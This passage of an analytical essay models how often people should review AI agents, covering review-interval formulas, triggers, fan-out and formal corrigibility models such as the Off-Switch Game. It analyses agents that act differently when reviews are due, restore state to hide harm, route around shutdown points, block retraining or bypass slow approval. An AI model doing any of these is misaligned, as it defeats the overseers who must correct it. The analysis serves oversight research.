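The calculation so far assumes that the first review after a problem starts will find it. Suppose instead that a review misses an existing problem with probability m, independently of earlier reviews. The problem waits T/2 on average for its first review, and each miss adds another T. The chance of at least one miss is m, of at least two is m², and so on, so the average number of misses is m + m² + m³ + …, which equals m/(1 − m). The mean wait becomes

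T/2 + Tm/(1 − m),

and the best interval becomes √(2c(1 − m)/(ph(1 + m))).

| Chance that a review misses the problem | Mean wait if reviews stay 3.2 h apart | Best interval | Cost per hour at that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 h | 3.2 h | $32 |
| 20% | 2.4 h | 2.6 h | $39 |
| 50% | 4.8 h | 1.8 h | $55 |
| 90% | 30.4 h | 44 min | $138 |

Following this table can backfire if m rises when reviews are more frequent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews can get worse when approval requests become too frequent or too hurried. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of problems at 2.6-hour intervals but 50% at 1.8-hour intervals. At the faster pace, problems wait an average of 2.7 hours instead of 1.9.

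It is also doubtful that her reviews are independent of each other. If she missed the wrong merges because she doesn't know that two customers can share a name and a birthday, she will miss them again this afternoon. Extra reviews by the same person help with lapses of attention, but problems she misses through lack of knowledge need a reviewer who knows different things. An estimate of m therefore needs to use problems known from a source other than her reviews.

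### Where the square-root rule breaks down

The rate h describes harm that builds up between reviews. It doesn't apply to irreversible steps, such as sending a customer file to a stranger, because a mistake there does the same harm whether the next review comes in a minute or a month. These steps need approval beforehand.

Other harm accelerates. Suppose that wrong merges lead to further wrong merges, so that harm grows with the square of the time, reaching $1,000 after one hour and $4,000 after two. A problem that starts at a random moment then does an average of 1,000 × T²/3 dollars of harm before the next review. With the same $50 per review and one problem per hundred hours, and ignoring the response delay, the best interval falls from 3.2 hours to about two. The delay now affects the best interval too, because an extra twenty minutes adds more harm when a problem is already large. A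 company with slow responders should therefore review more often: the best interval is 1 hour 48 minutes with a delay of twenty minutes, and 1 hour 19 minutes with a delay of two hours.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related calculation for the share of actions that a person reviews. If one unreviewed action can't make another more harmful, it is cheapest to review every action when the expected harm of each exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and to review none otherwise. If errors can spread through other unreviewed actions, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. For example, when an action's expected harm is 30% of the cost of reviewing it and errors spread fairly strongly, the formula puts the share to review at about a fifth. That share depends on how fast errors spread, which few companies will have measured.

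People rarely know p either, so they have to estimate it, partly from reviews that miss problems. A company whose reviewers miss half of all problems may conclude that problems are half as common as they are. Zhou and colleagues propose updating the estimated success rate as experience accumulates. In their method, α counts successes, β counts failures, and the estimate is α/(α + β). A new agent might start with α = 19 and β = 1, which assumes a success rate of 95%. After thirty correct steps, the estimate is 49/50, or 98%.

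After a long record of success, this estimate changes slowly. If the agent gets 1,000 steps right, and a website redesign then makes it fail on ten of the next twenty, the estimated success rate is still 98.9%, so the review schedule hardly changes even though the agent now fails half the time. Zhou and colleagues don't say how much weight old evidence should have. The change can also come from the model itself. Zhang and Esposito point out that a vendor can alter a model and keep selling it under the same name.

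The formula also assumes that when problems start is unrelated to the review schedule. An agent that behaves differently when a review is due would break that assumption. If it starts causing harm just after every review, problems go unreviewed for about T, instead of T/2 on average. If it also stops and restores everything just before the next review, a reviewer who looks only at the current state of the database will find nothing.

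Reviewing at random moments prevents an agent from exploiting a predictable schedule. If the chance of a review in the next minute is always the same, the average time from a problem's start to the next review is T, the average gap between reviews. The best average gap falls to √(c/(ph)), about 2.2 hours in the example, and the cost rises from $32 to $45 an hour. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how likely an agent is to exploit a predictable schedule, which the model can't estimate.

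Economists have studied cases in which inspection changes how human workers behave. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* (Bushman and Kanodia, 1996) shows how to weigh the cost of extra sampling against its gains when the main purpose is deterrence rather than finding faults afterwards. An inspection can then be worthwhile even if it finds nothing. Applying this to AI agents would require evidence that the prospect of review improves their behaviour.

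### Watching instruments

The sampling theorem, from communications engineering, seems to offer a rule for supervisors who can't estimate p or h. If a signal contains no frequencies above W cycles per second, samples taken more than 2W times a second are enough to reconstruct it completely. A needle whose fastest swing up and down takes ten minutes therefore needs checking slightly more often than once every five minutes.

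John Senders and colleagues applied the theorem to people in 1966, in an experiment that Moray describes. Observers watched four voltmeters whose needles moved randomly, some faster than others, and pressed a button when a reading passed a set limit. Beginners scanned the meters in various patterns, such as clockwise around the display. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the theorem predicted. They had evidently learned how fast each needle moved, although they became less aware of where they were looking.

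Moray mentions another researcher who failed to find this result in a closely related task and suggested that people follow the theorem only when they are working close to their limit. Critics also objected that the prediction depended only on how quickly an instrument's reading changes, while real instruments also differ in importance. A slow gauge on a reactor may deserve more looks than a fast one on less important equipment.

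Sampling fast enough doesn't guarantee that a supervisor knows what is happening now, which limits the sampling theorem's usefulness when she has to act. Reconstructing the signal at a given moment takes samples from both before and after it, so the theorem only guarantees that she can work out later what happened.

Many of the things an agent changes don't vary smoothly. A customer record, for example, can be deleted in an instant. A sudden change contains cycles of every frequency, so there is no highest frequency W, and no number of reviews per hour satisfies the sampling theorem. A reviewer can miss a gauge needle that jumps and returns between two glances, but a complete log will still show the deletion at the next review, although the reviewer will learn of it late.

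Moray suggests that this mattered less in 1980 because most processes under human supervision were slow. Designers may have realised that people couldn't control fast ones, and so either slowed them down or automated the control. He lists exceptions, including the first seconds of a failure in a nuclear power plant.

### Reviews that a signal starts

An event-triggered review can start in several ways. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a system with planned checkpoints in which the agent can also ask for help, and the program coordinating it can call in a person when behaviour is unusual or costs are rising. A review can also be triggered when the agent uses up a set budget of actions.

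The theoretical case for varying review effort is strong. In *Dynamic Sampling Applied to Problems in Optimal Control*, Assaf and Ritov consider a radar that tracks an object and can correct its course. They compare a fixed sampling rate with one that depends on the object's estimated position and how uncertain that estimate is. Their policy samples at a modest rate while the object seems well inside its permitted band. When the estimate reaches the edge, the policy examines the object closely before making a correction. This achieves much better control for the same average effort. An agent's supervisor could similarly save her most careful reading for when the evidence might lead her to stop the agent.

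Experiments with coding agents show why one fixed review interval works poorly. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a second language model inspect a coding agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps on 300 bug-fixing tasks and give it advice each time. Without inspection, the agent had solved 145 of the tasks. Of the 155 it had failed, it solved 24% when inspected every 3 steps, but only 14% when inspected every 15. Of the 145 it had solved, it solved at least 88% again at every interval, and sparse inspection used a third less computing, measured by the amount of text the models processed. The inspecting model was newer and larger than the agent's, so frequent inspection may have helped partly by supplying more good advice, not only by catching errors sooner.

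Wang and colleagues then varied the interval, lengthening it by a fixed number of steps, up to a maximum, whenever an inspection found at most minor lapses, and returning it to its starting length after a serious one. With this schedule, one type of agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did unmonitored, and another solved 47 more. The monitor could also reject a step before the agent took it, so the figures don't isolate the effect of timing. *An economic evaluation of variable sampling interval Shewhart control charts for means* (1987) models a similar method of factory inspection, in which the wait until the next sample from a production line depends on the result of the last one.

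Triggers fail when nobody has thought of the right signal. Wang and colleagues also tested a monitor that intervened when the agent's actions matched known patterns of trouble. The agent failed 152 tasks under this monitor, and in 35 of them its actions never matched a pattern. Typically, the agent had followed an ordinary-looking sequence of steps but edited the wrong part of the program, made a faulty repair, or fixed only half the bug.

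Under the cost model, a trigger that catches three quarters of problems as soon as they start leaves only a quarter for scheduled reviews to catch. The best interval between scheduled reviews then doubles to 6.3 hours, and the cost falls from $32 to $16 an hour. But each false alarm leads to a $50 review, so the trigger costs more than it saves if false alarms come more often than about once every three hours.

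Keeping some scheduled reviews also guards against a trigger that has stopped working. If a supervisor gets no alerts, she can't tell whether the trigger is broken or the agent has made no mistakes unless she reads some work that wasn't flagged. Reading this work also lets her estimate the share of problems that the trigger catches.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers approached review intervals by asking how long a person can leave a robot alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, plot a robot's effectiveness against the time since its user last paid attention to it. The curve falls, and the time it takes to reach the lowest acceptable level is the robot's neglect time. If NT is the neglect time and IE the effort of each interaction, measured roughly as time, the user spends a fraction IE/(IE + NT) of her time on one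 robot. The number of robots she can run at once, called fan-out, is the inverse:

fan-out = (IE + NT)/IE.

An agent that can run for 3.2 hours before a half-hour review has a fan-out of 3.7/0.5, or about seven. The ten-times-faster agent, which can run for only 19 minutes, has a fan-out of 49/30, or about 1.6. One reviewer now seems able to manage the fast agent, which she couldn't keep up with before, because the robot in the formula waits while its user deals with it. If both agents pause during each half-hour review, the fast one runs for only 19 minutes in every 49 and does about four and a half times as much as the slow one instead of ten.

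The robot in Olsen and Goodrich's main example also stops when it meets an obstacle, so neglecting it for too long mostly wastes time. An agent that has begun merging the wrong records keeps going at full speed, so its neglect time should be based on the harm it can do unattended, not on how long it stays busy. Olsen and Goodrich warn against judging a robot by neglect time alone, since slowing it down lengthens the neglect time without making the robot any better at its task. A supervisor worried about harm, however, might want to slow the agent.

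In practice, the formula overestimates how many robots one person can manage. Each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the user has to remember what each one was doing. Users may also step in early with robots they don't trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its user thinks it can. In a user study, both of the commonly used fan-out models overestimated the number of robots a person could manage. The more the user's estimate differed from the robot's ability, the further the actual number fell below the limit that ability alone would set.

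Interaction effort is hard to measure directly, since nobody can see which agent a supervisor is thinking about at any moment. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate it from measurements of how long robots stay active and how many a person actually keeps going. Suppose a supervisor believes that a review takes her half an hour, but she can keep only four agents going when each can run for three hours. The fan-out formula then gives an effort of one hour per agent. She probably spends the extra half hour switching between agents and finding her place again.

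Fan-out also relies on averages, which don't show when requests for attention arrive together, as they can. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. If one agent asks a question it could have answered itself, it may delay another agent that needs the person.

A standard queueing formula shows how long such delays can get. Suppose each agent needs a half-hour review every 3.2 hours on average, at random times. With four agents, the reviewer is busy 63% of the time and a request waits 26 minutes on average. With six, she is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is more than four and a half hours. She could avoid most of this queue by spacing out scheduled reviews, but she can't choose when event-triggered reviews arrive, so anyone relying on them has to leave her a good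 deal of idle time.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance and tracking how long requests wait and how quickly people approve them. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Air traffic controllers took similar measures on their own in studies that Moray cites. When they had more aircraft to handle, they first monitored fewer details of each. If that wasn't enough, they called in a colleague, turned aircraft away or held them to a rigid flight pattern.

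## What formal models of human correction assume about time

The square-root rule treats correction as finding a problem and stopping it. People can also correct an agent by retraining it so that it no longer makes the same mistake. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, have built mathematical models of how people retrain agents or switch them off. The results depend on how much an agent can do before it is corrected, and in several of the models it cannot act at all before then.

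### Low-stakes alignment

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed working first on "low-stakes" situations, in which no small number of decisions matters much. People there care only about an AI system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, they retrain it on what it did, and its behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens.

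In the formal version, an AI makes T decisions one after another (T now counts decisions, not hours). The bound r, which Christiano writes as ρ, is the most that the choice at any one step can change the expected outcome if an aligned model, one that does what people want, makes all the later decisions. Training lags behind by k decisions, the latency, so people can train the AI on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k. The goal is to fall short of what an aligned model would have achieved by at most a constant times rk√T, written O(rk√T).

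Because r is defined assuming good decisions afterwards, it measures the harm that remains after a competent clean-up. This is small for a reversible mistake and the full harm for an irreversible one. But r excludes the harm from an agent that blocks its own retraining, because the definition puts an aligned model in control regardless of what the agent does. That case must be ruled out through k, which has no fixed value if the agent can postpone its retraining. Christiano therefore requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

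The permitted shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions. With four times as many decisions, the permitted shortfall doubles, so the average loss permitted per decision halves.

### Why the inputs may change

Christiano replaces the assumption of a static environment with a bound on the agent's losses. When the company loads a competitor's records with the family name first, the agent may merge the wrong people for a while. Someone judges those merges, the company retrains the agent on them, and it adapts. Before the new data reaches it, the agent makes at most k decisions, each losing at most r, so the total loss is at most rk. If rk is small, the change does little harm.

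His argument that retraining is enough starts by assuming a perfect measure of each decision's value and, for simplicity, k = 1. Suppose an aligned model would earn €100 over three decisions. The AI's first decision lowers the highest achievable total to €98, its second does no harm, and its third lowers it to €97. The total shortfall of €3 is the sum of the losses at each step, or 2 + 0 + 1. The same addition works for any number of decisions, so the loss over a whole history can be analysed one decision at a time.

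Online learning, the study of methods that improve while in use, has bounds for such sums. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) considers problems in which someone must choose before seeing the loss, a measure of how bad the choice was, like a factory that learns the value of its products only after making them. Online gradient descent, one method for such problems, adjusts the next choice slightly in the direction that would have lowered the last loss. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) defines regret as the method's total loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight. For convex losses, gradient descent keeps regret after T choices within a constant times √T, and no method can guarantee a slower rate of growth. This standard setting assumes that each loss becomes known before the next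 choice.

### Latency counts decisions, not hours

A company that measures its retraining delay in hours can easily miss how large k is. One agent that acts every ten seconds makes 180 decisions in half an hour. A hundred such agents make 18,000. If no decision can lose more than €1, the most the company can lose before it retrains them is:

| Agents | Time until retrained | Latency k | Largest possible loss, rk |
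|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 min | 180 | €180 |
| 100 | 30 min | 18,000 | €18,000 |
| 1 | 1 week | 60,480 | about €60,000 |
| 100 | 1 week | 6,048,000 | about €6 million |

A company that can absorb a loss of €1,000 is in a low-stakes situation in the first row but not in the second, although no single decision is more dangerous. Faster agents, or more of them, can be enough to make a situation no longer low-stakes. The one-week rows may be closer to practice, since retraining means collecting and judging decisions, then training and deploying a model. A supervisor who can pause the agents can limit the loss much earlier, but loses their work until the new model is ready.

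The bound also takes longer to become useful. Suppose that each decision is worth €1 on average and that the constant is one. The permitted shortfall, k√T, then falls below the total value, T, only after k² decisions. With a half-hour delay, one agent reaches that point after 90 hours, and a hundred agents reach it after 9,000 hours, or just over a year of continuous operation. For an action rate of *a* decisions per hour and a delay of *D* hours, the wait is *a* × *D*² hours, so doubling the action rate doubles the wait and halving the delay cuts it to a quarter.

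Part of the wait arises because the bound is loose. In the convex case, the company could in theory run k separate models, each making every k-th decision, so that each receives its feedback before its next turn. Each model would have a regret of about r√(T/k), for a combined regret of about r√(kT), which falls below the total value once the company has made k decisions. Running 18,000 models would be impractical, but the calculation shows how much of the wait a tighter bound could remove. The company would still have €18,000 at risk in the first half hour under any training method.

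### Does the argument hold?

A cost function is convex if it is shaped like a bowl, so that moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. The costs used to train neural networks are not convex, and Christiano concedes that he can't prove the bound for them. He replies that if training fails to find the best possible model, this also hurts the aligned model in the comparison. The relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find, and any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He calls the argument heuristic and says he would revise it if experiments contradicted it.

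I find this persuasive about where training ends up, but less so about how long it takes. To decide whether half an hour between corrections is safe, a supervisor needs to know how many wrong decisions the agent will make while it learns, and comparing the agent with the best learnable model doesn't give her that number.

Assuming a perfect measure of value is a larger idealisation. Christiano notes that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years, so he settles for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time. Retraining every half hour doesn't help with such facts, because the feedback can't include information that nobody has yet.

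He also concedes that low stakes do not make a situation safe. Even if many safeguards allow only small changes, things could still get worse through thousands of steps that nobody understands. If every decision the hundred agents make does one cent of harm that reviewers fail to recognise, the loss before retraining is only €180, but over 2,000 working hours it adds up to €720,000. Retraining won't reduce this loss, because the reviewers have marked all those decisions as correct.

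A commenter on the proposal made a related point about new kinds of input. The model can learn from them as they arrive, so it no longer has to generalise to them in advance, but the training signal still must. Whoever judges the competitor's records must recognise a wrong merge in an unfamiliar format, or the company will train the agent to repeat it.

The same commenter wondered whether assuming fixed stakes favours training methods that raise them. For example, a company might give its agents wider access so that they collect more varied data, which raises r, or retrain them in large, cheap batches, which raises k. In an exchange about a similar worry, Christiano answered that low stakes are a property of the problem people face, so if a method introduces high stakes, that is a failure of the method, and the assumption doesn't excuse it. He admitted that the problem and the method aren't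 fully separate, since his definition of value depends partly on the training procedure.

### When the best decision keeps moving

The √T bound compares the AI with one fixed model. The inputs can still change, because a fixed model can respond differently to different inputs. A good record-cleaning model can handle both name formats, so receiving records in either format doesn't change which model is best. The best model changes when the same input calls for a different answer, as when a new law requires the company to keep dormant records that it was right to delete the day before.

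Christiano compares the real model with an aligned model that improves alongside it. He thinks similar methods can bound regret against this moving target, and that comparing with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training would also work. Neither approach covers a target that never stops changing.

For that case, researchers use dynamic regret, which compares the learner's total loss with that of a sequence of choices that may differ at every step. This standard is stricter, and the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that the problem becomes harder the more the sequence moves. Zinkevich measured this movement by the path length P, the sum of the distances between successive choices. If the best setting moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and back, P is 0.2, even though the setting ends where it began.

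As Zhang and colleagues recount, Zinkevich proved that gradient descent has a dynamic regret of at most a constant times √T(1 + P). They found a method that achieves √(T(1 + P)) and proved that no method can guarantee better. With steady movement, P grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret. For example, suppose the agent merges two records when their similarity, from 0 to 1, exceeds some threshold. The table gives the improved bound per decision, as a share of the largest possible loss and with the constant set to one:

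| Decisions | Best threshold fixed | Best threshold moves by 1 in total | Best threshold moves by 0.01 at every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 10% |

In the last column, more experience doesn't lower the bound. A learner falls behind if it makes small adjustments and overreacts to individual cases if it makes large ones. The bound on the average loss settles at about the square root of the movement per decision, so quadrupling the movement doubles the bound. Zinkevich's original bound is already above 100% after 10,000 decisions.

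Some changes add less regret than this. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant by Hall and Willett that counts only departures from a predicted path, so a threshold that rises predictably every Monday adds little. *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves tighter bounds for losses that vary smoothly, which help most when the environment is benign.

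Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the learner with the best choice for each individual case. In a stationary environment, those choices vary at random while the best fixed rule stays the same, so a learner that followed them would overfit. The company should ask how much its best rule changed this month rather than how much its cases varied.

These bounds still assume feedback after every decision. If feedback arrives k decisions late, the agent uses a threshold that is out of date by k times the movement per decision. Suppose the best threshold moves by 0.02 an hour and feedback takes half an hour. The agent's threshold is then out of date by 0.01 whether it makes 360 decisions an hour or 36,000, but the faster agent makes a hundred times as many decisions with it. If the agent's own actions cause the movement, the faster agent's threshold is also further out of date.

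### The Off-Switch Game

Models of switching an agent off usually address whether the agent would let people do it, rather than how often people must review it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to benefit a human but isn't sure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off, and her answer always arrives before the action.

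Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to a human and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits, and the human is rational and knows the action's value, she allows it if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. The difference, 2, is the robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

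The proof depends on an action being worth exactly as much after approval as it would be if taken immediately. If the delay reduces that value by more than 2, because an order expires or a fault spreads, the same robot does better by bypassing her, and by its own calculation this benefits her. Slow review therefore weakens the incentive that is supposed to keep her in control.

The action's value must also stay the same after she judges it. Suppose that, with probability s, the situation changes completely after she answers and the action's value is drawn again from the same distribution. Waiting is then worth 9 − 2.7s, which falls below 7 once s exceeds about 74%. If waiting also reduces the payoff by 1, the threshold is about 37%.

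Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error through a number β that makes wrong answers more likely when little is at stake. In the example, when β = 5, she refuses 12% of good actions, and waiting is still worth 7.9. When β = 10, she refuses 27% of good actions and allows 12% of bad ones, which lowers the value of waiting to 6.3, so the robot acts without her. In the model, β is a fixed trait, but the same person might have a β of 5 with ten minutes to think and 10 with ten seconds.

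A more uncertain robot is more inclined to wait, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) cautions that too much uncertainty would make the robot too inefficient to be useful.

Hadfield-Menell's slides for the talk *The Off Switch* distinguish two kinds of difficulty in switching off an agent. The ordinary engineering difficulties include the losses from a shutdown and the problem of telling whether one is necessary. The extraordinary difficulty is an agent that prevents the shutdown. The off-switch game models the extraordinary difficulty, but most of the response delay comes from the ordinary ones.

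Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions to future work. They point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide. Their game excludes this because the human's answer is the robot's only way to learn more. Nine years later, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) instead had the human communicate her preferences before the robot chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer. It still models a single exchange and leaves repeated interaction to future work.

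### The vigilant human

The model in Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) requires more of the human. The agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent responds to her request. Carey and Everitt call the human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than shutting it down. They prove that the agent's overall expected value to her is not negative if she is certain to be vigilant, the agent always obeys, and shutting it down would not itself do harm on average.

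To extend this to a longer task, Carey and Everitt treat each time step as a separate copy of the problem, in which the agent can shut down, so the human can intervene between any two decisions. A supervisor who looks every half hour can't do this, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their condition "requires constant supervision" and may be impractical.

The model can allow for a gap if we treat the half hour as one step. Vigilance depends on the information the human has, so a supervisor can be vigilant at 9:00 even if the agent goes wrong at 9:10. But she has to be right about the odds, because the definition uses the agent's actual behaviour, including what it will do later, rather than her opinion of it. Suppose the agent will do €50 of useful work in the next half hour but might also cause €4,000 of damage. If the chance of damage is 1%, the expected value is +€10 and she may let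 the agent run, but at 2% it is −€30 and she must stop it.

The boundary between the two cases is a 1.25% chance of damage in a half-hour. By the rule of thumb used earlier for rare events, she would need about 240 half-hours without damage to be 95% confident that the chance is below that. If she can't tell which case she is in, she can stay vigilant only by shutting the agent down whenever she is in doubt, which the definition allows. If she looked more often, she could shut it down less often.

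Carey and Everitt require the human to be vigilant with probability one, because during any lapse she could be harmed by failing to control the agent. They also describe an agent that needs no supervision because it shuts itself down whenever it should. This removes the timing problem, but the human no longer has the same control. If she changed her mind about what she wanted, the agent might not act on the change.

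### Many rounds

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds. A corrigible agent is, roughly, one that accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi gives the agent separate goals for deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, and weights the safety goals more heavily than the task. In each round, the agent can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human answers within the same round.

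In the model, the environment changes only when an action goes ahead, so it stays the same while the human thinks. The deference goal rewards waiting and penalises acting directly, so the ideal agent asks the human in every round. The model includes no penalty for the time the human takes to answer.

Nayebi's main result for many rounds gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The limit is proportional to the errors in what the agent has learned and how it plans, and to the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, which has one term per round. Here γ is the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the current one.

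The theorem's conditions make this factor grow quickly. They require three safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is a total that includes the four safety weights. One of the margins can be no larger than the smallest of these weights, so B is more than four times that margin. Therefore 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1, and γ below 1/9. Each extra round then multiplies the limit by more than nine. If the limit is 1% for one round, it is over 10% for two, over 90% for three, and above 100%, and so uninformative, for four or more. The limit is an upper bound on the probability of failure, so the actual probability may be lower, and the limit is zero for any number of rounds if the agent learns and plans perfectly. But with a fixed amount of error, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only for very short tasks.

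The guarantee that the human benefits overall also requires vigilance. In addition, it requires even the worst safe round to bring at least as much benefit as the best possible round. Taken literally, this means every round must be as good as possible, and the formula then permits no error.

Nayebi models the slow deterioration that worried Christiano. A "control meter" between 0 and 1 records how much control people have lost, and risky actions raise it. A corrigible agent must not choose actions that raise it more, on average, than doing nothing would. If the agent commits none of the listed failures, the theorem guarantees that the chance of losing nearly all control is at most 95% over ten rounds and 99.9% over 900. Nayebi correctly describes this chance as strictly bounded away from 1, but limits this high are little help in choosing a review interval.

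He also proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and this resembles approving an agent until the next review. But the check needs a complete description of the environment, so its result can stop applying before those steps are over if a colleague makes an unexpected edit.

### Intervention at certain moments only

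An earlier model, from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), comes closer to periodic review because the human can shut the agent down only in certain situations, called button states. The agent has a 10% chance of a sign error in its goals, and half the time this error leads to a loss of 50. This possible loss contributes −2.5 to the expected value, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she instructs.

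If the path to the loss passes through a button state where the programmers have hard-coded the agent to obey, she can stop the agent and gain 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent knows it must obey her in that state, so if another path avoids it, the agent takes that path and she loses on average again.

A scheduled review is a button state that occurs at set times, so any harm that takes less time than the review interval can begin and end between reviews. This can happen even if the agent is not trying to avoid the reviewer.

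*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. It analyses an agent that regards its goal as settled and knows that people might revoke it at any moment. Clark argues that such an agent has a reason to make a veto less likely, and could do so without harming anyone. In the extreme case, people keep a veto that they can never use. A supervisor whose next review comes after the job is finished already has such a veto over that job, whatever the agent's goals are.

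## Approvals that go out of date before they are used

A person who must approve an agent's action beforehand can stop it in time, but the facts behind her approval can change before the agent acts. Suppose an office agent checks a shared calendar at 10:00, finds the large meeting room free at 3:00 on Thursday, and asks the office manager whether it may book the room. A colleague books the room at 10:25. The manager has other requests to answer first, so she doesn't approve the agent's request until 10:42. The agent then books the room without checking the calendar again, and the room is double-booked.

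The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a fact and acting on it, here 42 minutes. In computer security, the resulting flaw is called "time of check to time of use". The room was free when the agent looked, and the manager had no reason to refuse, so neither judged badly. Thinking harder at 10:42 wouldn't have helped her unless she had rechecked the calendar.

### The gap in ordinary tasks

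Lilienthal and Hong counted how many everyday agent tasks contain such a gap. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, travel bookings, office files and Slack messages. They dropped the tasks built around malicious instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They read each task's user request and reference sequence of tool calls to check whether a later call relied on information from an earlier call still being accurate. They labelled 56 of the 66 as vulnerable, meaning that a change between the two calls would undermine the later one, whether or not anything actually changed during the task.

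Lilienthal and Hong first tried rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with a gap, but this only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They also built a monitor to detect pairs of tool calls that a language model had marked in advance as risky. It caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, but only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned itself. The monitor's risk ratings were based on the descriptions of the tools, whereas Lilienthal and Hong had also considered the request and the plan when they labelled the tasks.

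Joining the two calls into a single tool shortened the gap much more. In the Slack tasks, the average time between the calls fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the agent no longer stopped to interpret the first result. This also limits what can be checked, since a joined tool can confirm that a room is free but can't check whether it suits the meeting.

With all three defences in place, the share of completed runs with a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, that is a drop from eight runs to five, which could easily be due to chance. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why so few runs were vulnerable when most plans were.

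### Pages that change while an agent thinks

Browser agents have longer gaps because they reason about a page between looking at it and clicking. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages of their own and on five cases from real websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance. Their own pages changed on a fixed schedule while the agent was deciding. On one, the agent had to buy a plane ticket if it cost no more than $600, but the price rose from $500 to $700 before the click. On another, a one-time login code expired.

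Seven of the ten agents failed in all fourteen cases. The other three failed in nine and passed five, all of which involved something moving or appearing on the page. These three select a button by its identity instead of its position on the screen, so if the button is gone, the click usually fails instead of landing on whatever replaced it. This didn't help with the plane ticket, because the button was still there and only the price had changed. Some failures were mild. On Yahoo Finance, for example, an agent failed if it reported a share price that the page had since updated.

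Jiang and colleagues then added a check before each action. While the agent is choosing an action, a program records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If the record is empty just before the agent acts, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program cancels it and alerts the user. They tested the check on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, running each of the fourteen cases ten times. The agent had failed in every case without the check and never failed with it. Telling the agent to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference.

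The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and shortened the gap from about ten seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds. In 2,000 further trials designed to stress this remaining gap, five changes went undetected.

These results count wrong actions, not finished tasks, so a program that cancelled every action would also have had no failures. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that websites often change in harmless ways, such as showing a new advertisement, which can also stop the agent. They don't report how often harmless changes stop it.

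### A small field

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers on keeping agents' actions within bounds, published in July, found only these two papers on the check-to-use gap. Rashidi argues that the same mistake, checking an authorisation once and trusting it forever, also appears elsewhere under other names. For example, a permission granted for one part of a task may stay valid after that part is finished, and a user may approve a plug-in once and never be asked about it again.

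Rashidi admits that the search was not exhaustive. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, September 2026) cites more than a dozen systems that check or coordinate agents' actions around the moment they take effect, so either the field grew quickly over the summer or the survey missed part of it. Even so, there are few experiments, and most used small sets of tasks that the researchers had written or labelled themselves.

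### While a request waits for a person

When a person must approve an action, the gap includes the time the request waits in their queue. In the calendar example, that wait is 40 of the 42 minutes, and the whole gap is about 250 times as long as a browser agent's ten seconds. If colleagues take a slot like this one every four hours on average, the earlier exponential formula gives a 0.07% chance of losing it in ten seconds and a 16% chance in 42 minutes.

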